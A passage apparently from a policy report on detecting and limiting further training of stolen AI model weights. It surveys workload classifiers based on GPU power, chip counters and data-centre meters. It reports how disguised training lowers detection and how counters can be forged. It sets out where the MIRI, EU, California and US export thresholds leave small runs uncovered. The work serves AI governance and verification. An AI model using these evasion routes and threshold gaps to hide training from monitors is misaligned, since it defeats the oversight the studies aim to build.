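Network traffic differs even more. Suppose 16 servers, each with eight H200s, run separate copies of the worked model. At the single-server speeds given earlier, they would together read and write about 150,000 tokens a second, or roughly 5 megabits per second as plain text. If several such groups trained all the model's weights together, each group would exchange about 2.1 terabytes of gradients per update. Even at one update every ten minutes, that is 28 gigabits per second, more than 5,000 times the traffic from running the model.

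Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a survey of ways for countries to check one another's compliance, suggests using this difference. An inspector could restrict the outside connections of each group of, say, 128 chips so that text gets through but gradients don't. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising options, partly because it needs no access to the operator's code.

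### Measuring the power of a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and took about ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting data or sitting idle. For each model, they recorded inference, full fine-tuning, adapter training, and training that processes several small batches before each update.

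They then trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, to sort the traces into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data. Such a fast probe may not be necessary, since accuracy was still 95% with only one reading for every 256 in the original recordings.

The study covers adapters but not RL. Its inference traces include only prompt reading, not token generation, which makes up most of an RL rollout. It therefore doesn't test whether a classifier would mistake generation for training, which could happen because memory speed limits both generation and the optimizer update.

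A November study largely removes this doubt, at least for one chip and a small model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 that ran and trained a model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work (generating tokens, reading prompts and idling) so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of training, which included full fine-tuning and adapters, but only 0.6% of the windows of token generation. This study did not test RL either.

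Kimpson also ran the detector continuously for a day of mostly permitted work, interrupted by 188 episodes of training that lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These results depend on a sound reference recording of the permitted work. When the recording was faulty, the detector never raised an alarm, so it missed every episode.

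### Reading the chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips already report their own power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a study from June, read these counters once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the chip. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200:

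- 867 runs of training, 42 of them with adapters and about half of them disguised
- 352 runs of inference, including large language models such as DeepSeek-V3
- 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining

One classifier used 30 seconds of readings to identify whether a chip was training, with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other activity. It was at least 99% accurate on a GPU model left out of its training data, probably because it had seen the same jobs on other chips. The runs included no reinforcement learning.

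Both error rates are low for one chip, but false alarms add up across a data centre. If 10,000 chips were all running models, a classifier that wrongly flags 3.1% of windows would be flagging about 300 chips at any moment. Kimpson's detector, at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, would raise about 1,100 an hour. A monitor could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a real training run would set them off on many connected chips for days. False alarms from a legitimate service that resembled training would be harder to dismiss, because all its chips might trigger them together.

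Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on at most eight GPUs at a time, far fewer than the 208 H100s that full fine-tuning of the worked model needs. They expect training on large clusters to be easier to classify because it requires so much communication between servers. Their results suggest the same, since the classifier detected at least 99.6% of training on several GPUs even when they disguised it.

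### Reading the power of a whole data centre

An inspector may not get close enough to put a probe on every chip. In October, Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a meter on a building's power supply would be enough to distinguish training from inference. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one. A large training run took 90% of the power used for AI in half of their five-minute traces, and inference took that share in the other half. Small training and fine-tuning jobs used the remaining 10% in both.

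The method looks for the rhythm of the large run and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, a technique also used in sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It detected at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms on 1% of the inference traces. The meter only has to take two readings a second.

The study doesn't show how well the method detects fine-tuning. In the simulation, fine-tuning has a somewhat slower rhythm than the large training run and a deeper drop in power. But it appears only in the background of both kinds of trace, so the detection rates apply only to the large run. The simulation includes neither adapters nor RL. The simulation of inference is also less certain than that of training, which draws on published measurements. The researchers built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real traces.

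Work other than training can also produce a regular cycle. In a further test, Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers five simulated loads that don't train a model, including inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. All three classified each load as training at least 97% of the time. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers that only read prompts, or that process a large batch of requests offline, might have a similar cycle. A thief running a stolen model on a large batch job could therefore appear to be training it.

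Power draw is a much weaker guide to how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much energy A100s use per operation under different conditions. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine can do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips work faster in some formats than in others. Under the strictest conditions, in which the inspector could also rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. An inspector with only a power meter might therefore know that a cluster was training but not whether the job was small or large.

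### How well the methods hold up against concealment

All four classification studies also tested an operator who tries to hide training:

| Study | What it measured | Adapters tested? | RL tested? | Ordinary training | Hardest concealed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on up to eight GPUs | Yes | No | 98.2% accuracy over all runs | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | Yes | No | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra check |
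| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | No | No | At least 96% detected | 27% detected in five minutes; 87% in a day |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200 | Yes | No | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected |

In the two studies with the largest collections of real recordings, a disguised form of adapter training was the hardest to detect. An adapter has few weights to update, so the update is brief and leaves less of a trace. The low detection rates are for a classifier that was not trained on examples of that disguise. When Rahman and Tajdari added such examples to the training data, their classifier detected every case.

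Concealment also slows training. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a job would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Continued pretraining of the worked model on a trillion tokens would then take between 250,000 and 590,000 H100-hours instead of 180,000. In the simulated data centre, the most effective disguise required 93% more compute for the same result, according to a test on a very small model. These increases matter for a large run, but they would hardly deter anyone from an adapter job that takes 12 H100-hours.

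Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that classifying workloads by their power draw would probably be difficult if a state were trying to evade it. The newer results are more encouraging, but they come from small groups of chips or from simulation, and each covers only the disguises its researchers thought of. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates workload classification as ready to use where the operator cooperates and as needing more engineering where the operator doesn't, which still seems about right.

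### What changes with reinforcement learning

*Jet-RL* (2026) divides RL into generating tokens, reading prompts and training. Running a model involves only the first two. In systems where the phases take turns, studies cited by Gholipour et al. found that generation took from 70% to over 90% of the time, while Gholipour et al. measured 49 to 58% in their own tests. Morrison and colleagues call the generation phase of Olmo 3's RL "functionally identical" to large-scale inference.

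A monitor would therefore see training on only a minority of the chips. At Reflection's ratio, a perfect classifier would label about 4,700 of the 26,000 chips in the large run as training and the rest as running a model. Training's share of the power can be even smaller. By the wattages given earlier, the training chips in Olmo 3's RL drew 8 to 13% of the GPU power. A meter at a site where Cursor only generated rollouts would have recorded no training.

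The training cluster still performs backward passes and updates, but it updates much less often than the chips in these studies did. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every five-second training trace contained at least one complete update, and Kimpson excluded windows with only part of a training step from the detection rates. Cursor's training steps took 5 to 15 minutes. If each step ended in a single update, fewer than 2% of randomly chosen five-second windows would contain one. Someone monitoring continuously could wait for the update, and the backward passes in between should also look different from inference. It is unknown how reliably a classifier would recognise those passes without an update.

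The data-centre method has a similar problem. It searches for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second, and a five-minute step takes about 90 times as long as the slowest of these. There may be faster cycles within each step, as the cluster works through many small batches, but whether they would be visible at the building's meter is also unknown. Kimpson and colleagues note that a monitor could search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of data.

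The method still detected every run in tests where the main training run's share of the AI power fell to 20%, but other training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. In an RL run, inference would use the rest instead, and the training share might be closer to 10%.

Kimpson's November recordings are the best evidence that RL might still be detectable. Some RL systems alternate between generating text and training on the same chips, and *CTRL* (2026) describes one that does both at once. When Kimpson's single chip switched between inference and training, the detector caught every training episode that Kimpson scored. When the chip did both at the same time, the detector flagged every window that contained a complete training step. Training would probably stand out in RL systems that share chips in these ways. However, Kimpson's model was about 6,000 times smaller than the worked model, and a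 small model can complete an update far more quickly.

RL would also be harder to block with the network limits that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Cursor's generating clusters needed roughly 70 megabits per second for new weights. That is about 14 times the text traffic of the 128-chip group above, but only 1/400 of its gradient traffic. A limit set well above the text traffic might therefore let the weights through, so an inspector would have to set it close to the text traffic to block them.

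### Could a monitor recognise rollouts?

Rollouts use the same software as ordinary inference, but Gholipour et al. point out that the workload differs slightly because the next update may have to wait for the slowest rollout. If it does, the load on the generating chips should fall as the last few rollouts finish and rise again when the next round starts, about every 18 minutes in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the stages of RL can have different power demands, which might make this cycle easier to detect.

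A generating cluster also receives new weights after every training step or every few steps, whereas a server running a finished model loads its weights once. The cluster produces huge amounts of text that never goes to any customer. A cloud company could in principle check for both signs without reading the text.

These differences look promising, but none of the four classification studies tested them. Many developers now overlap generation with training, which would weaken the slow cycle. A company might also run a large private batch job for ordinary reasons, such as producing synthetic data.

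### Is the difference disappearing?

Ansari warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate. Cursor's setup supports this, since some of its chips switch between serving customers and generating rollouts for training. The amount of compute is also becoming a less useful clue. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that letting a finished model reason longer or try many times to get better answers can take as much compute as a small training run.

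In every study so far that used real hardware, classifiers recognised undisguised training on individual chips with high accuracy, including when the same chip was also running inference. Training has to change the weights, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove the extra work this takes. Supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining and undisguised adapter training should therefore remain easy to recognise on monitored chips.

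It is getting harder to tell from a chip's activity whether it is helping to train a model or only running one. A chip that generates text may be answering a customer or producing rollouts for a training cluster in another country, and its power draw may be the same in both cases. As generation takes up more of the work in reinforcement learning, monitoring will miss a larger share of that work unless it also covers the cluster that does the training.

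### Who can take the measurements?

All of this assumes that someone can take the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp say their probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. A meter on the building's power supply is less intrusive, but somebody still has to install it and protect it from tampering.

Built-in counters need no extra equipment, but whoever controls the machine can falsify their readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log, and that a privileged user of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The paper also tests an alternative in which an outsider sends the chip timed puzzles. Slow answers can reveal that the chip is in use, but not whether it is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results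 hold only if the chip's maker secures the counters, the channel that carries the readings, and the monitoring software.

It therefore matters whose chips the thief uses. A cloud company controls the host computers that run its customers' software, so it can read the counters itself and largely trust them. A thief who rents from one could be caught this way, if the company looks. A state or company with its own data centre would have to agree to monitoring, and one using stolen weights would have good reason to refuse.

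Scher and Thiergart would therefore locate the chips before trying to classify what they do. They doubt that anyone could reliably find secret data centres, so they would track chips from the factory onwards, through inspections or hardware that reports its location. They also warn that many small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could together do a large training run. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But that would only locate the building, and the smaller RL run described earlier would give off relatively little heat, since it needs just 130 chips and 0.2 megawatts.

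Correctly detecting training would not show that the model was stolen, because cloud customers fine-tune models every day and none of these methods involves reading the weights. A cloud company that saw a customer training a model would need a further reason to investigate, such as a warning from the developer whose model was stolen. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, and an insider could say where the weights came from.

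## Would existing and proposed compute limits cover a stolen model's further training?

Compute limits would cover large training runs on a stolen model but not small ones. The strictest proposal so far would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP. For the model in the worked example, that would stop continued pretraining on a trillion tokens but allow adapters, ordinary fine-tuning and an RL run at least six times the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Laws already in force in Europe and California have much higher thresholds. A thief would not report a training run, so in practice such rules depend on the companies that own the chips or rent them out.

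### A proposed ban above 10²³ FLOP

The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It isn't about theft, but its limits would apply to anyone in a member country:

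- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, share the code and data, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is illegal.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is illegal.
- Any cluster with more than the computing speed of 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility.

The draft treaty counts as post-training any training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect. Continuing to pretrain such a model on a trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and would therefore be illegal, although a developer could get permission to use five times as much compute on a new model. Scher and colleagues explain that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so nobody can stop people from using them, but governments might still prevent large modifications.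 People could therefore keep running older models and post-train them up to the limit. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model, because its developer can't recall it either.

The lower threshold looks less safe for a stolen model than for a new one. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, but that figure covers all of those models' training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a similar amount on top of an existing base model and made it a strong reasoner. Removing a model's refusals can take less than a hundredth of the threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the effect of post-training compute on ability is much less certain than that of pretraining compute.

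The ban above 10²³ FLOP would do more to stop broad improvement. If the stolen model had already been trained with 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, another 10²³ would add only 0.07 points on the AIME curve used earlier. That extra compute could still produce a useful gain in a field neglected in earlier training. At 10% utilisation, the final run for Thomson Reuters' legal model would have taken at most about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

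The draft counts RL as training but doesn't specify whether the compute for generating rollouts counts towards the limit. If that compute counts, 10²³ FLOP would cover about 390 billion tokens of RL on the example model. If only the training passes count, it would cover 520 billion.

Any fixed limit also weakens as training becomes more efficient. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, 10²³ FLOP in two years would achieve what takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP now. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, and the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training.

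### How far 16 chips would get

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be "unprecedentedly long and might be detected". But the limit for a stolen model is 10²³, and the same chips would reach that in a tenth of the time. The calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast as in 16-bit, and 50% utilisation:

- 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
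- 10²³ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With the more cautious ones used for the worked model, the job takes much longer:

| Total FLOP | 8-bit at 50% | 16-bit at 30% | RL, 16-bit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7.3 days | 24 days | 72 days |
| 10²³ | 73 days | 8 months | 2 years |
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |

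An undeclared cluster could therefore take between ten weeks and two years to reach the post-training limit. Two years is more realistic for RL, and by then free models would probably have surpassed the further-trained stolen model.

Memory also limits what so few chips can do. Sixteen H100s hold 1.28 terabytes, which is enough for an 8-bit copy of the worked model but only a quarter of what full fine-tuning needs, even with the most memory-efficient method. Full fine-tuning in GPU memory would therefore need a declared cluster even if it lasted only a few minutes, but training an adapter might not. A small team also wouldn't need to declare the eight H200s it takes to run the model, because each counts as one H100.

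The cluster limit works only if inspectors can find the clusters. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. The RL run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would probably be fairly easy to find because it uses 26,000 chips, but it is also 200 times over the limit on training compute. A run at that limit needs about 130 chips for 90 days, which is close to the size at which clusters become difficult to find.

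### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation for the regulator. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold as a modification that takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The test applies only to outsiders, since later training by the original developer never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of drafts.

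For the worked model, whose original training took about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's part of the training of Composer 2 used nine times that much compute. Continued pretraining on a trillion tokens would use less than a tenth of the threshold.

The rule gets weaker as the stolen model gets more valuable, because the threshold is a third of the original training compute and rises with it. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP, a thief could add up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming a provider, which is more than the large RL run used. At 10% utilisation, that would take about 43,000 H100s running for 90 days.

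Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that modifiers who can't be expected to know or estimate the original compute use a fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models in the Act's "systemic risk" category. A thief with a closed frontier model would probably come under the second threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the large RL run would count after all.

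Becoming a provider would not make the training illegal. A provider's duties apply only to models offered on the EU market, so someone who kept the model private would have none.

The main change in 2026 was to enforcement. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers could matter if a company sold a product built on stolen weights. The EU also revised how the Act takes effect through the Digital Omnibus package. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* highlights later deadlines, simpler duties for smaller organisations and new restrictions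 on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes. None of these changes affects the one-third test.

### California's running total

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. In principle this works well for stolen models, because even a small amount of further training on a very large model could bring the total above the threshold.

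It is less clear whether the law would treat the thief as the developer. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", which might exclude the compute someone else used to train the original model. On that reading, none of the runs estimated here would make the thief a frontier developer. The law's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

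SB 53 does more to regulate the developers whose weights might be stolen. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights. But they have to report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury, because otherwise it doesn't count as a "critical safety incident". A cloud company might therefore never hear about a theft that could have prompted it to check its customers more closely.

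The table applies the three tests to further training of the worked model. The last column includes Moonshot's original training.

| Further training | FLOP added | MIRI draft | EU: over a third of the original? | Total for SB 53 (limit 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 100 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | no report needed | no | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Full fine-tuning, 10 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ | no report needed | no | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
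| RL, 20 billion tokens | 5 × 10²¹ | no report needed | no | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| RL, smaller run | 10²³ | report; at the limit | no | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Continued pretraining, 1 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | banned | no | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Continued pretraining, 15 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | banned | yes | 8.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's part of Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | banned | yes | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| RL, large run | 2 × 10²⁵ | banned | yes | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
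| RL, very large run | 9 × 10²⁵ | banned | yes | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |

Even the largest run stays just below California's limit. A stolen closed model might be much closer to it at the start.

### What a cloud company could notice

Cloud companies already record who rents their chips, how many and for how long. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, ask whether these records could expose a customer who splits a large training job into parts that each look too small to report. They borrow the idea from banking, where regulators look for people who break up large cash transactions.

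Their method first checks each job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that exceeds any of the three limits goes on a list of possible training jobs. The software then adds up each customer's listed jobs, whether they ran one after another or at the same time while exchanging data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in a since-revoked US executive order, they suggest listing any single job of 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

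The proposed speed limit is meant to ensure that training a frontier model within it would take at least three to four years, by which time the field would have moved on. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model, the limit would be the peak speed of roughly 800 to 1,100 H100s. The large RL run far exceeds this, but the smaller RL run on 130 chips and continued pretraining on 256 chips are both far below it.

The method counts the most compute the rented chips could theoretically perform, not what they actually perform, which makes a large difference for RL. At 10% utilisation, the large run performs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips could have performed 2 × 10²⁶, which is over the 10²⁶ limit. Chips that only generate rollouts also count in full. However, so does ordinary inference, so any company serving a model on a few thousand chips might come under suspicion. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections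 because they assume that only a few companies operate at this scale. That assumption is already doubtful, since 26,000 H100s would now fit in a medium-sized data centre.

Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real workloads, but argue for it on the grounds that splitting or disguising a job can't reduce the computing it needs. The method also requires cloud companies to share records with one another or with a regulator. They now do this only in part, and several governments would have to agree on how it should be done. Seferis and Fist recognise as a gap fine-tuning that needs little computing. They are concerned about openly released models, whose safeguards anyone can remove this way, but a stolen model has the same weakness.

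### The American rule on remote access

The United States has long restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but not the renting of chips located elsewhere. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decided in 2009 that those controls did not cover cloud computing. BIS changed that position in November 2026 with a new rule, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions.

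The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

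In 90 days, 758 H100s provide about 1.6 million chip-hours. That is nine times what the worked model needs for continued pretraining on a trillion tokens, and almost six times what the smaller RL run needs. The large RL run would need 34 times the threshold. The rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to rent enough chips for a Composer-sized project, but would not affect anything smaller. It counts computing for any purpose, so it would restrict running a stolen model on that scale as much as training it further. It does not cover chips made and used within China, or a criminal group based in a country without an embargo.

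Coverage depends heavily on whether suppliers know who the final customer is. An earlier US rule on selling chips to China, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to check their customers' identities and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The November rule also removed the only American export classification written for model weights, although export law has a specific category for the chips a thief would use. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created the weights classification for certain advanced closed models, but the government announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework.

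### Proposed remedies

Dispersed hardware weakens any limit that depends on the size of a single cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends countering this with chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and thresholds for memory as well as computing speed.

Scher and colleagues measure clusters by speed alone because they consider memory less important overall. For a stolen model, memory may well be the better measure for full fine-tuning and continued pretraining, since even a short job needs a lot of it. But a memory threshold low enough to cover adapter training would also cover many people who only use large models.

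Chip tracking would start at the factory. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for them, and two or three companies dominate production of the memory. Under their draft, each country would update a register of its clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Each country would also have to find the chips already sold, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. To cover small runs, the register would have to account for almost every chip, since the 130 chips in the smaller RL run are about five in every million sold by the end of 2025.

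Governments could instead use forensic accounting to trace spending on chips. Scher and colleagues suggest examining chip distributors' sales records and interviewing technicians who build data centres. They put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for the smaller RL run would cost about $4 million and those for the large one about $800 million. Spending $800 million would be much harder to explain away than spending $4 million, which many companies spend on computing for ordinary reasons.

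The treaty would also give whistleblowers protected channels and let member countries request inspections at short notice, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Whistleblowing is more likely to work on larger projects, which need more specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for frontier research. But training an adapter might involve only two or three people, all of whom took part in the theft.
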